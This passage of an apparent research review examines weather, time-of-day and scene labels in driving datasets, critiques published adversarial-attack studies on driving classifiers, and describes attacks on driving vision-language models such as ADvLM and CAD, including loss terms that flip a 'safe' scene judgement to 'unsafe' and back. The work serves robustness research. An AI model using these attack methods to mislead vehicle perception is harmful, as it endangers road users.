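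Weather labels are also correlated with time of day. Of nearly 28,000 night images, 82% are labeled "clear" and only 121 are labeled "overcast" or "partly cloudy". Clouds are hard to see in the dark, so annotators probably chose "clear" for almost any dry night. A classifier could then learn to treat darkness as a sign of clear weather, and an attack that changes "overcast" to "clear" might work by adding features typical of night images. Reporting weather results separately for day and night would show whether this happens.

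The labels also don't record intensity, so "rainy" covers everything from a few drops to a downpour. Becker and colleagues ran a vehicle detector on these images and found that its behaviour in daytime rain, snow and overcast weather differed from its behaviour in clear weather about as much as it differed between training and validation images taken in the same conditions. Night made about four times as much difference. A detector may therefore process many daytime "rainy" frames much as it does dry ones.

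### Honda Scenes

Narayanan, Dwivedi and Dariush built the Honda Scenes dataset specifically for scene classification (*Dynamic Traffic Scene Classification with Space-Time Coherence*, 2019). Over six months, they filmed 80 hours of driving around the San Francisco Bay Area, using two vehicles with different cameras. Three people annotated each task and cross-checked the results.

The labels apply to stretches of video and cover four attributes. Road environment is urban, local (residential), highway or ramp. Weather is clear, overcast, raining, snowing or foggy, and the road surface is dry, wet or snowy. Road places include intersections, railway crossings, tunnels and construction zones, and most have separate labels for approaching, entering and passing. Later papers describe the classes differently. For example, *Context-Aware Multi-Task Learning for Traffic Scene Recognition in Autonomous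 Vehicles* (2020) lists "rural" instead of "local" and has no snow classes.

BDD100K has far fewer labelled frames than Honda Scenes but much more variety, because each BDD100K frame comes from a different video. *Dynamic loss balancing and sequential enhancement for road-safety assessment* (2022) takes three frames per second from 80 training and 20 evaluation videos in Honda Scenes, which gives 760,000 and 160,000 frames. Neighbouring frames are only a third of a second apart, so they show nearly the same view.

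For weather and road surface, Narayanan and colleagues used about 3,000 images per class and left out fog because it was too rare. The Bay Area has no snow, so they filmed snowy roads separately in Japan. A classifier could therefore get "snow" right partly by recognising Japanese roads. In the examples they show, snowy regions of the image influenced the prediction most, which suggests that the classifier used the snow, but it could have used the look of Japanese roads as well.

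They measured performance with the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's "rain" predictions that are right with the share of rainy frames it finds. The average for weather was 0.83, and it rose to 0.91 when they blanked out vehicles and pedestrians. Road environment was much harder to classify. Even with the traffic removed, the F-score was 0.91 for highways but 0.20 for ramps and 0.33 for local roads, which the classifier often confused with urban roads.

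### Newer datasets and clean accuracy

Li and colleagues reviewed the available scene datasets and found no common standard for naming the classes. They assembled their own set, Driving Scene Identification, from BDD100K, Honda Scenes, a collection of roadworks footage and YouTube videos. It has 31,835 images and 24 classes across seven attributes, but each image comes with a label for only one of them. (Dolphins and DriveLM, two question sets for vision-language models, record scenes as written answers instead of fixed classes.)

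On BDD100K, their model labelled 92.7% of test frames correctly for time of day, 81.8% for weather and 78.6% for type of place. These figures may be slightly high, because the method picks training images that resemble the test images. The effect is probably small, since ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, scored 92.7%, 80.6% and 77.7% when trained on all the data. So even without an attack, good classifiers mislabel the weather in almost a fifth of BDD100K frames.

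All five models in that comparison scored between 80% and 82% for weather, so the labels themselves may partly limit accuracy. The same type of network reached 92.2% on the weather images in Li and colleagues' own dataset, which has more evenly balanced classes and no "partly cloudy" class, the one most easily confused with its neighbours.

Li and colleagues' best weather accuracy on Honda Scenes was only 68.6%, using every hundredth frame. Narayanan and colleagues reported an F-score of 0.91 on the same dataset, but they used a balanced selection without fog. Results from the same dataset are therefore not necessarily comparable.

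Accuracy can fall much further when the images come from a new source. In *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026) trained four networks to classify weather as clear, rain, snow, fog or sand, using 9,105 images from five weather collections, most of them not taken from the street. Average accuracy per class was 94% to 95% on images from those collections, but 58% to 74% on 1,886 street-view images. Adapting the networks to unlabelled street-view images raised the street-view accuracy to between 79% and 85%.

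The adapted networks still recognised only 50% to 64% of the clear street-view frames. Maghsoumi and colleagues write that adaptation preserved performance on clear weather, but in their results accuracy fell by about 14 points for two of the four networks. They also used accuracy on the street-view test images to decide when to stop training, so the adapted results are somewhat inflated. Such a classifier is an awkward target for an attack study because it already mislabels up to half of the clear frames, and clear weather is the condition a vehicle would encounter most often.

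*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest recent collection, with 503,875 images from 227 public videos. Its labels cover 12 attributes, such as weather type, visibility, ground condition and glare. The paper's best model had an F-score of 0.99 for weather type on the paper's own test images. On three outside datasets, it scored 0.80, 0.89 and 0.97 without attention layers, which weight parts of the image, and 0.81, 0.90 and 0.98 with them.

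### Dusk, drizzle and other borderline frames

Some frames have no clearly correct label. Day turns into dusk gradually, and drizzle may leave no visible trace except a damp road. Li and colleagues found that annotators sometimes couldn't identify the weather at night and marked those labels as missing. Ouattara and colleagues call the line between medium and high intensity fuzzy and say it adds errors to their labels.

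Borderline frames can make an attack look stronger than it is. On a frame between day and dusk, the classifier's scores for the two labels are likely to be close, so a very small perturbation can swap them, and the new label may be as defensible as the old one. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 100 frames "day", of which 20 are close to dusk. An attack changes the predicted label on 18 of those 20 and on 10 of the other 80. The overall success rate is 28%, but the rate on plainly daytime frames is 12.5%.

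As a check, a tester can have several people label each frame independently and report the attack's success separately for frames on which they all agree. Ouattara and colleagues already use three annotators and take the majority label, but that label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or 2–1, so the tester needs the individual votes.

Some labels can be based on measurements instead of opinion. If a recording includes the time and the vehicle's position, the height of the sun can define dusk. Ouattara and colleagues are building a collection that pairs road-camera images with readings from nearby weather stations, which would allow rain labels to be defined by a limit in millimetres per hour. Honda Scenes uses a visual limit, under which a road surface counts as snowy only if snow covers more than half of it. Such rules make labels consistent, but a frame with 49% snow cover is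 still borderline, so testers should report results near the limit separately.

### Unbalanced classes

When one class dominates, overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on the others. In BDD100K, 8,843 validation images have a weather label, and 5,346 of those are labeled clear. If an attack made a previously perfect classifier answer "clear" for every image, the classifier would get every rainy, snowy and foggy frame wrong and still have 60% accuracy.

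Averaging the accuracy of each class, as Maghsoumi and colleagues do, exposes the problem, because "clear" scores 100% and the other five classes score zero, giving an average of 17%. Another option is to test on equal numbers of images from each class. For a study of object detectors, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) used 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather from BDD100K's validation set. It left out fog because 13 foggy images were too few to be representative.

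Averaging accuracy by class does not help with fog, because BDD100K's validation set has only 13 foggy frames and each one is worth almost 8 percentage points of the class's accuracy. Even if a classifier labeled all 13 correctly under attack, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on foggy frames would extend down to about 75%. A robustness study should therefore report the number of images per class alongside accuracy, and should make no claim about fog from this validation set alone.

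Some researchers make up for the shortage of foggy images by adding synthetic fog. *A system of vision sensor based deep neural networks* (2021) combined the 143 foggy images in BDD100K with synthetic ones to balance a set of 7,900 images in five classes, so roughly nine in ten of its foggy images must be synthetic. Li and colleagues also added synthetic fog. However, a network may learn to identify fog by faint traces of the software that made it, much as it might learn camera grain as a sign of night. Testers can check for this by scoring real and synthetic fog separately.

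### Near-identical frames in training and test sets

Frames from the same video can be nearly identical. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier can score well by memorizing particular streets. Ouattara and colleagues' split has this problem because all 227 of their videos contribute frames to both sets. Their training frames are about 63 video frames apart on average. If they were evenly spaced, every test frame would be within about 31 frames of a training frame from the same video, or about one second at 30 frames per second.

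The lower scores on outside datasets fit this explanation but don't prove it, because those datasets also define their classes differently. One, for example, counts fog with rain as fog. Measuring the effect of the overlap alone would require training the same model again with whole videos held out and comparing the results.

Overlap between training and test frames probably inflates measured robustness as well as clean accuracy. Training widens the gap between the correct label's score and the others on the training frames. Near-copies in the test set are likely to share that wider gap, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change their labels. The inflation could be even greater for adversarially trained models, because they have trained on perturbed versions of almost the same images. Overlap may also make a universal perturbation look more general than it is, if the perturbation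 was computed on frames of the same street that appears in the test set.

Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the recordings before picking frames from them. Narayanan and colleagues went further by splitting Honda Scenes so that training and validation drives do not overlap geographically. KITTI's training images also come from video, as the release of the three frames preceding each one shows, so researchers need to take the same care when re-splitting them.

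BDD100K has a lower risk of overlap between training and validation data because it labels only one frame per video, but a single ride can produce several videos. Becker and colleagues therefore grouped images by the first part of their names, which up to 48 images share, and treated each group as a unit. Only one group appeared in both the official training and validation sets, and they removed its three training images.

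If recordings have no such identifiers, a tester can search for the training image most similar to each test image. Li and colleagues do this by comparing the features that a network extracts from each image, although they use the matches to choose training data. A tester could use the same search to find near-copies and remove them before the robustness test.

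## Experiments on image classifiers

Attacks on driving-image classifiers have targeted several kinds of labels, some much closer to scene labels than others. Wang and colleagues attacked labels for object types, while Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) attacked labels for steering direction in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*. The most direct evidence on scene classification comes from *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, in which Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) attacked labels for weather and road surface but left the size of their perturbations unclear.

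### The early KITTI study

Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to sort KITTI images into seven object types. They merged KITTI's class for sitting people into "pedestrian" because it had so few images. After six passes through the training data, the network labelled 80.94% of unaltered images correctly. Wang and colleagues call the task scene recognition and define a scene by the layout of its objects, but they also describe the network as detecting vehicles and pedestrians.

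The network was attacked with FGSM and DeepFool, both white-box and untargeted. Its accuracy, averaged over ten runs, fell to 11.66% under FGSM and 6.49% under DeepFool. If both attacks ran on the full test set, FGSM caused the network to misclassify at least 86% of the images it had labelled correctly, and DeepFool at least 92%. The true rates could be higher, because some of the remaining correct answers may be for images that the network had misclassified before the attack.

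Wang and colleagues report a sharp drop in accuracy to 11.66% under FGSM, but they do not state the ε they used. If ε was 2/255, a nearly invisible change was enough to make the network misclassify most images. If it was 80/255, anyone could see the change, and some of the smaller objects might be hard for a person to identify. Either value could produce this accuracy, so the result can't be compared with those from other studies.

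DeepFool has no fixed perturbation budget and keeps altering an image until its label changes, so low accuracy is almost guaranteed. The size of the perturbation it needed would be more useful, but Wang and colleagues don't report it. The attack may have changed every label, despite the remaining 6.49% accuracy. The network mislabelled about 19% of the images before any attack, and DeepFool normally moves an image away from whatever label the network currently gives it. If this produced the right label for a third of the mislabelled images, accuracy would be about 6.4% even with every label changed.

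The clean accuracy of 80.94% is also hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the number of test images in each class. Cars are the most common objects in KITTI's street scenes. If they made up 70% of the test images, the network would be only about 11 percentage points more accurate than a program that labeled every image "car". If they made up 80%, the difference would be about 1 point. Accuracy was already about 75% or higher after the first pass through the training data, which would fit a network that began by predicting the most common class.

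A large share of cars among the images would also affect how to interpret the attack result. Most successful attacks would then have changed "car" to another label, and an untargeted attack succeeds whether that label is "van" or "pedestrian". Wang and colleagues don't report which wrong labels the network gave.

They then retrained the network on FGSM images with the correct labels, a defence called adversarial training. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 11.66% to 75.24%. They describe this as reducing the attack's success rate to 24.76%, but that figure is 100 minus the accuracy, so it includes images that the retrained network would have mislabelled even without the attack. If the retrained network still labelled 80.94% of unaltered images correctly, the attack may have caused errors on only about 7% of those.

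Wang and colleagues don't report the retrained network's accuracy on clean images, so we don't know how much the defence reduces it. They also didn't test the network against DeepFool or any other attack stronger than FGSM. A network can learn to resist a single-step attack and still fail against one that takes many small steps. It is also unclear whether they computed new FGSM images on the retrained network or reused those made for the original. If they reused them, 75.24% only measures how well the old perturbations transferred.

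### One label for the whole frame

Chernikova and colleagues gave each camera frame one of three labels: left, straight or right. They took 33,608 frames from a public steering challenge run by the online school Udacity, cropped them, shrank them to 128 × 128 pixels and derived the labels from the recorded steering angles. The labels describe what the car should do next rather than where it is, but like a scene label, each one applies to the whole frame. About 70% of the frames were "straight", 15% "left" and 15% "right".

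They trained two networks, named Epoch and NVIDIA after the designs they adapted. Both were clearly more accurate than always answering "straight", which would have been right about 70% of the time. They then used Carlini and Wagner's L2 method to attack 300 images from all three classes, trying to force each of the two wrong labels on every image, for a total of 600 targeted attacks.

| | Epoch | NVIDIA |
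|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25 million | 467 million |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| L2 norm at which all attacks succeeded | 0.82 | 121.01 |
| Average change per value, in grey levels | 0.94 | 139 |
| Time to compute one perturbation | about 5 seconds | about 25 seconds |

The average changes are root-mean-squares calculated from the reported norms. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values, and dividing 0.82 by the square root of that number (about 221.7) gives 0.0037 on the scale from 0 to 1, or just under one grey level out of 255. Most of the 600 attacks needed a smaller norm, since 0.82 is the norm at which the last one succeeded.

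The Epoch result is strong evidence that a tiny change to a whole frame can force a chosen label. The boundary between "straight" and "left" is an arbitrary cut through a continuous range of angles, but the result doesn't depend on borderline frames. The 600 attacks included changing "left" to "right", which requires crossing the whole range for "straight".

The NVIDIA result is much harder to accept as it stands. An average change of 139 grey levels is more than half the range from black to white. Turning any image uniformly mid-grey requires an L2 norm of at most 110.9, because no value is more than 0.5 from the middle. A norm of 121 is therefore more than enough to erase the road completely.

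Yet Chernikova and colleagues write that the attacked images look very similar to the originals, only darker. They attribute the darkening to the L2 norm, but that norm penalises brightening and darkening equally. They may have measured the two models on different scales. If the 121.01 refers to pixel values from 0 to 255, it equals 0.47 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about half a grey level per value. The NVIDIA model would then be easier to attack than Epoch. Or a few images may have needed huge changes and set the figure for all 600, while typical images needed far less.

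The difference matters because Chernikova and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA is more robust because it is more complex. Even if the norms are right, a comparison of two models is weak evidence for this explanation. Almost all of NVIDIA's 467 million parameters are in a single layer, since the network doesn't shrink the image before connecting every remaining value to 582 units. The two models also differ in depth, in how they normalise the input, and in whether they use dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

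In a second experiment, Chernikova and colleagues had the Epoch model predict the steering angle itself, and attacked it on 100 images. The median perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.05. Spread evenly over the image, that would change each pixel value by about a seventeenth of a grey level, which rounding would erase. The attack multiplied the squared error by 2.4 on the median image and by 69 in the worst case.

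In their scenario, the attacker has taken over one of the car's electronic control units and replaces the camera's images on the car's internal network. But the attack takes five seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video. The attacker would need much faster hardware, an attack that requires less computation, or a pattern computed in advance.

### One pattern for a whole clip

*UniAda* tests a perturbation computed in advance on three models that output steering and acceleration. The attack adds the same perturbation to every frame of a short driving clip to make the model both steer right and speed up. The test uses 14 clips of 15 to 66 frames each, seven simulated and seven real, with two of the real ones from KITTI. The perturbation changes each pixel value by at most 2 grey levels in simulated clips and 5 in real ones.

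The researchers compared this with attacks that compute a new perturbation for every frame within the same budget. The table gives the average change in steering and speed from the model's output on the unaltered frames. The researchers used CILRS and CILR, two closely related models, for the simulated clips and MotionTransformer for the real ones.

| Attack | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
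| *UniAda*, one pattern per clip | 29.2°, 22.3 km/h | 25.6°, 19.6 km/h | 3.5°, 11.0 km/h |
| Perturbation Attack, one pattern per frame | 16.6°, 18.9 km/h | 13.3°, 15.0 km/h | 2.7°, 1.5 km/h |
| FGSM, one pattern per frame | 1.0°, 10.8 km/h | 0.7°, 7.4 km/h | 1.1°, −0.4 km/h |

FGSM barely moved the steering of the simulated models, while the shared pattern moved it by more than 25 degrees. A tester who had used only FGSM would have concluded that their steering was fairly robust, and could make the same mistake with a scene classifier.

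Surprisingly, one shared pattern did better than a new pattern for each frame. An attacker who can choose any pattern for each frame could always choose the shared one, so the best frame-by-frame attack must be at least as strong. The Perturbation Attack, the frame-by-frame method, must therefore have stopped well short of the best perturbation. It was designed for 3D object detectors, and UniAda adapted it to steering and speed.

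The two real clips, from KITTI, were harder to attack. The shared pattern moved the steering by 2.9 degrees and raised the speed by 7.2 km/h in a right turn, and by 0.7 degrees and 11.7 km/h on a straight road. MotionTransformer also receives optical flow, which the attack did not alter, and the researchers suggest that this made the model harder to mislead. Only this model was tested on real clips, so the difference could be due to the model, the footage or both.

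The success rate depends heavily on how large a steering change counts as success. For CILRS, steering changed by more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of frames, but by more than 28 degrees on only 45.4%. For MotionTransformer, the figures were 33.5% and 5.3%. A scene label needs no such threshold because it either changes or stays the same.

The patterns in *UniAda* are "universal" in a weaker sense than those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who tested theirs on new photographs. *UniAda* computed each pattern from a clip and scored it on the same clip, whose consecutive frames show much the same street. An attacker would need to know the footage in advance. The patterns also transferred poorly from CILRS to CILR, although the models differ only in that CILRS also predicts speed. The tests were open-loop, so the wrong steering never changed what the camera recorded next.

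### Weather and road-surface labels

Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on three sets of driving frames. The labels were sunny weather, light rain or heavy rain for images from the Carla driving simulator; sun, rain or snow for real driving frames from RobotCar; and asphalt, cobblestone or sand for Road Traversing Knowledge (RTK). They wanted to know how wrong labels would affect a controller that adjusts a car's speed and steering to the grip of the road, but also report the classifiers' accuracy before and after an untargeted PGD attack.

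| Dataset | Images per label | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minimum success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, weather | 4,000 | 98.6% | 0% | 100% |
| RobotCar, weather | 2,000 | 95.6% | 69% | 28% |
| RTK, road surface | 400 | 94.2% | 80% | 15% |

The last column is calculated from the two accuracies, assuming both refer to the same images. Each dataset has equal numbers of images per label, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would score only 33%. This makes the clean accuracies more informative than the one for KITTI.

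So PGD can defeat a weather classifier completely, at least in a simulator. On real images, it left most labels unchanged. This may be because the classifier for simulated images relied on faint traces of the simulator's software, as it might with synthetic fog. But Yang and colleagues didn't investigate the difference, which could also come from the images or from how well the attack worked on each model.

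The significance of these results depends on the attack's budget. Yang and colleagues give it as δ = 255 but do not name the unit. If each pixel value may change by up to 255 grey levels, the attacker could replace any frame with any other. A competent attack with that budget should not leave 80% of the labels intact, although one that took only a few small steps might.

Yang and colleagues use the L2 norm in their proofs, so 255 could also be an L2 norm for pixel values from 0 to 255, which equals 1 for values from 0 to 1. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, it would allow an average change of about two thirds of a grey level, which no one would notice. This reading fits better with the rest of the paper, where a defended classifier can provably withstand perturbations with L2 norms between about 0.6 and 2.3. However, the paper doesn't give the image size or the number of PGD steps, so this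 reading is a guess.

They also don't describe how they divided the frames into training and test sets, so near-identical frames across the two sets may have inflated both accuracies. None of the three datasets tests classification of highways versus city streets or of time of day.

### What carries over from driving commands

Networks that classify steering direction and networks that classify scenes compute their scores in the same way, and an attacker can follow the gradient of either. The ranking of attacks should therefore carry over from steering to scene labels, with attacks that take many small steps doing more damage than those that take one large step. One pattern can probably also affect many similar frames, as in *UniAda*, since universal patterns exist for ordinary photographs too.

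Attacking several outputs at once probably works on scene classifiers too. On CILRS, a pattern that targeted both steering and speed moved the steering by 29.2 degrees, compared with 23.7 degrees for a pattern that targeted steering alone. Both searches had the same budget, so the steering-only search evidently missed a better pattern. If a scene classifier has separate outputs for weather and time of day, one pattern may be able to change both, turning "rain, highway, night" into "clear, highway, day", though no one appears to have tried this.

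The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Steering models output a number, which shifts a little with every small change to the image, while a label changes only when its score falls below another's. Yang and colleagues tested both types of model on the same images, which is rare. Besides the classifiers, they trained models that predict a number for road grip, reusing layers from a trained classifier. Under PGD, the mean squared error of these models on the RTK images rose about 25-fold, from 0.017 to 0.43, while the classifier for the same images kept 80% accuracy. On the Carla images, both types of model failed badly.

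Steering networks and scene classifiers also need different information from the image. A steering network has to find the road edges and lane markings, which cover a small part of the frame. Signs of rain or darkness appear nearly everywhere. This may suit a whole-frame attack, but it also gives a scene classifier more evidence for the correct label, and only a test on scene labels can show which effect is larger.

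*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an attack on a network that labels dashboard-camera images "red", "green" or "null", depending on the traffic light. Changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 input values was enough to change the label. Unlike a whole-image perturbation, this attack alters very few values, though it may alter them strongly. It shows that a label for the whole frame can depend on very few pixels. A label such as "night" would probably be harder to change this way, because darkness covers the entire image and a traffic light only a small part of it.

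### The missing test

Recent work has not followed up on the weather results of Yang and colleagues. No attack on a driving classifier for weather, road type or time of day appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

Several papers with "weather" or "rain" in their titles use weather as the means of attack rather than the target. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) adds artificial raindrops and lighting changes to photographs so that models misidentify objects such as buses, dogs and umbrellas. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) does something similar with fog in remote-sensing images. *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* simulates rain and snow to compare training methods on two collections of street-view images. Such attacks can't simply be reused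 on weather labels, because if an attacker adds visible rain to a dry scene and the classifier labels it "rain", the label is correct.

Changes in brightness raise the same problem for time of day. The attack in *ALA* alters an image's lightness and had the second-highest success rate among the unrestricted attacks tested on the Places-365 photographs. On a driving frame, a strong enough change in lightness could make day look like dusk even to a person. A small L∞ budget avoids this by keeping the correct label clear.

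BDD100K would suit a direct test because its labels apply to whole images. The tester could train a standard classifier such as ResNet-18 and at least one newer design on the official training images, keeping all images from the same ride in either the training or the test set. Fog is too rare to include, but each of the other five named weather labels has at least 738 validation images, enough for a test with 700 images per label.

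If the classifier labelled 80% of the 738 rainy images correctly, about 590 would be left to attack. That is enough to measure a success rate of 50% to within about 4 percentage points. The tester should then repeat the experiment on images from elsewhere. DENSE++, a dataset that Li and colleagues describe, has 12,997 images from Northern Europe with labels for daytime, precipitation, fog and road condition.

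The attack should start from the full 1280 × 720 frame and compute the gradient through any resizing. Budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels per value would range from nearly invisible to faintly visible. At each budget, the tester should run FGSM, then PGD with many steps and several random starts, and save every attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file before classifying it. Random noise of the same size would show how many labels change when the perturbation isn't computed from the gradient. DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack could estimate the smallest change that alters each frame's label, reported as an average per value so that image size doesn't distort it.

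The tester should run targeted attacks toward every wrong label, because the direction of the error matters. Yang and colleagues count mistaking "sunny" for "rain" as safe, since the car only becomes more cautious, but they don't count the reverse as safe. A table of how often each label is mistaken for each other label would separate these errors, which overall accuracy combines. The tester should also record whether an attack on the weather label changes the labels for road type or time of day, and report results separately for frames on which human annotators disagree.

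The tester should compute a universal pattern on some rides and score it on others, preferably from a different city. This would correct the main weakness of the test in *UniAda*. Running each pattern on the other classifiers would measure transfer, which matters most to an attacker who can't obtain the vehicle's model.

If PGD changed most weather labels at a budget of 1 or 2, scene labels would be about as easy to change as the steering labels in the Epoch model. If most labels stayed the same at a budget of 8, even with many restarts, having few classes and evidence spread over the whole frame would seem to make the classifier harder to attack. The results may also differ between attributes, since day and night look so different that a time-of-day classifier could have wide margins, while "overcast" and "partly cloudy" are hard to tell apart even without an attack.

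## Experiments on vision-language models asked about the scene

Since 2024, researchers have attacked vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, to change their answers about weather, time of day and type of scene. A VLM has no fixed list of labels and can answer "What is the weather like?", "Is it day or night?" and "Should the car slow down?", so one perturbation may make several answers wrong at once.

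### From image to answer

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) built Dolphins, a driving VLM that has since become a common target of attacks. Its image encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called features. The features of a picture and a sentence point in similar directions if the sentence fits the picture. In Dolphins, a connecting module condenses the features of the video frames, and a language model uses the condensed features and the question to write an answer.

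The language model writes one piece of text, or token, at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each of these probabilities also depends on the image and the question. If the model has written "The weather is" and gives "rainy" a probability of 0.6 and "sunny" 0.3, the attacker has to reverse their order, much as with a classifier's scores. An attacker who knows the parameters can backpropagate from the word probabilities through the language model and the image encoder to the pixels, so FGSM and PGD work on VLMs too.

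A vision-language model's answer, unlike a classifier's label, depends on the wording of the question as well as the image. A perturbation that changes the answer to "What is the weather like?" may have no effect on the answer to "Is it raining?". The tester also has to decide when two answers count as the same label, since "rainy", "wet weather" and "it is drizzling" could all be correct for one frame.

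Ma and colleagues left the CLIP encoder unchanged when they trained Dolphins on driving data. CLIP is public, so an attacker who guesses which version a VLM contains can compute gradients through the encoder without having the rest of the model. Researchers still call this a black-box attack, although the attacker knows the part of the model that processes the pixels. (*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies transfer between driving VLMs for printed patches.)

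Ma and colleagues count weather, time of day and location as part of the operational design domain, and want the vehicle to use them in planning, for example by keeping a longer distance on snowy days. Dolphins took an average of 1.34 seconds per answer on a data-centre processor. That is too slow for steering but could be fast enough for identifying the weather, which rarely changes within a second or two. Some questions cannot be answered from the image. In one demonstration, Ma and colleagues used examples in the prompt to teach Dolphins that the light inside a tunnel does not indicate the time of day.

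### The questions and their scores

The Dolphins questions fall into six categories: weather, traffic, time, scene, objects and detailed description. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score the answers with a mixture of accuracy, a language score for the wording, and a "GPT score", which is a grade from another AI model. The final score is the average of the six category scores. A dataset they built from these questions has 486 unperturbed question-answer pairs. If that is the full set and the categories are equal in size, each has only 81 questions.

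*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) pairs 4,871 frames from the driving dataset nuScenes with an average of 91 questions each. The questions cover the important objects in the frame, then what those objects may do next, and then what the car should do. They have little to do with weather or time of day, so a lower DriveLM score is weak evidence about scene labels. Sima and colleagues scored the answers by comparing their structure and meaning with reference answers. Later attack papers average four or five different measures.

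A mixed score can drop without any label changing. If a model's answer changes from "It is a rainy day and the road is wet" to "rainy", the weather label is the same, but the language score may be much lower. Labels can also change without the score dropping, because answers that an attack accidentally corrects can offset those it spoils.

### One pattern for a whole sequence

*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented ADvLM as the first attack made for driving VLMs. Like *UniAda*, it adds the same pattern to every frame of a sequence. The pattern also has to work for different wordings of a question.

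ADvLM first has OpenAI's GPT-4V rewrite each question in several ways that keep its meaning. It then selects the frames used to compute the pattern, starting with the first frame and repeatedly adding the one whose attention map least resembles the average of those already chosen. An attention map shows where the model draws its information from. For Dolphins, ADvLM uses six frames. It then searches for a single pattern that works across these frames, the reworded questions and simulated changes of viewpoint. The budget is ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search takes 50 steps of 0.004, or about one grey level.

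The table shows Dolphins' scores before and after each attack. The attacks are white-box except in the last column, where Zhang and colleagues computed the pattern on a DriveLM model and transferred it to Dolphins.

| Category | Clean | FGSM | PGD | ADvLM | ADvLM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 48.75 | 47.27 | 32.43 | 31.09 | 43.83 |
| Traffic | 52.82 | 52.99 | 40.67 | 41.06 | 49.98 |
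| Time | 39.71 | 46.62 | 36.51 | 39.36 | 39.17 |
| Scene | 43.31 | 45.46 | 33.04 | 32.60 | 36.17 |
| Objects | 29.79 | 23.60 | 22.15 | 17.44 | 28.70 |
| Description | 41.37 | 45.71 | 36.83 | 36.45 | 39.44 |
| Final score | 42.63 | 43.61 | 33.60 | 32.99 | 39.54 |

On Dolphins, ADvLM reduced the weather score by almost 18 points and the scene score by almost 11, but barely affected the time score. Ordinary PGD reduced scores nearly as much overall, and reduced the time and traffic scores more. So most of the damage to Dolphins comes from a standard attack with a large budget rather than from anything specific to driving.

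ADvLM's extra steps matter more when the wording of the question changes. On DriveLM, with the original questions, PGD lowered the final score by 14.06 points and ADvLM lowered it by 16.97. When Zhang and colleagues averaged over five wordings, the drops were 1.67 and 6.62 points. This advantage would matter less against a vehicle whose software always asks about the weather in the same words, because an attacker who knows the wording can compute the pattern for that one question.

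Zhang and colleagues also tested models that drive. In the Carla simulator, the infraction score, which falls as a vehicle commits more violations, dropped from 0.787 to 0.599 under ADvLM and to 0.608 under PGD. They also added the noise directly to the camera images of a test vehicle that took its commands from Dolphins. The vehicle left its route in seven of ten runs with the noise and in none of ten without it. The instruction was "go straight", so the runs don't show whether a wrong answer about the scene contributed.

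### Reversing "safe" and "unsafe"

Wang, Zhang and colleagues call their attack Cascading Adversarial Disruption, or CAD. It neither uses the victim model's parameters nor sends it queries. Instead, it computes the noise on CLIP by minimising a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 0.75 · L_text + 0.05 · L_safety + 0.75 · L_shift

All three depend on the cosine similarity between feature vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

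L_text pulls the image towards a false description. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the features of the perturbed image and those of the description, so it gets smaller as the two become more alike. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the description by starting from a wrong driving decision and working backwards to mistakes that would explain it. At a red light, the description might say that the light is green, the cars ahead are about to move and the car should therefore accelerate.

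L_safety is the part closest to an attack on a scene label. CLIP compares the frame with two sentences, "A safe driving scenario" and "An unsafe driving scenario", and converts the two similarities, s_safe and s_unsafe, into probabilities:

p_safe = e^(s_safe) / (e^(s_safe) + e^(s_unsafe))

In effect, CLIP is now a scene classifier with two labels. If it chose "safe" for the clean frame, the loss is, apart from a constant factor,

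L_safety = log p_safe − log p_unsafe = s_safe − s_unsafe

Suppose the similarities are 0.25 for "safe" and 0.22 for "unsafe". The loss is then 0.03, and CLIP's label flips once the attack pushes the loss below zero. If CLIP labels the clean frame "unsafe", the signs are reversed and the attack pushes the label towards "safe". This direction is probably more dangerous for a vehicle, because CLIP then labels a dangerous scene "safe".

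L_shift is the cosine similarity between the features of the clean and perturbed images. Minimising it moves the image away from its original meaning without specifying a new one.

Removing L_safety weakened the CAD attack by 13.94% on average, compared with 19.66% for L_text and 15.22% for L_shift. Much of CAD's strength therefore comes from terms other than L_safety, so its results are not a test of the safe–unsafe label alone.

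Wang and colleagues used the same perturbation budget as for ADvLM (ε = 0.1) and 160 steps. Every attack in the table below is a transfer attack, computed on another model and then applied to Dolphins.

| Category | Clean | FGSM | PGD | ADvLM | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 51.14 | 71.59 | 48.89 | 46.22 | 36.75 |
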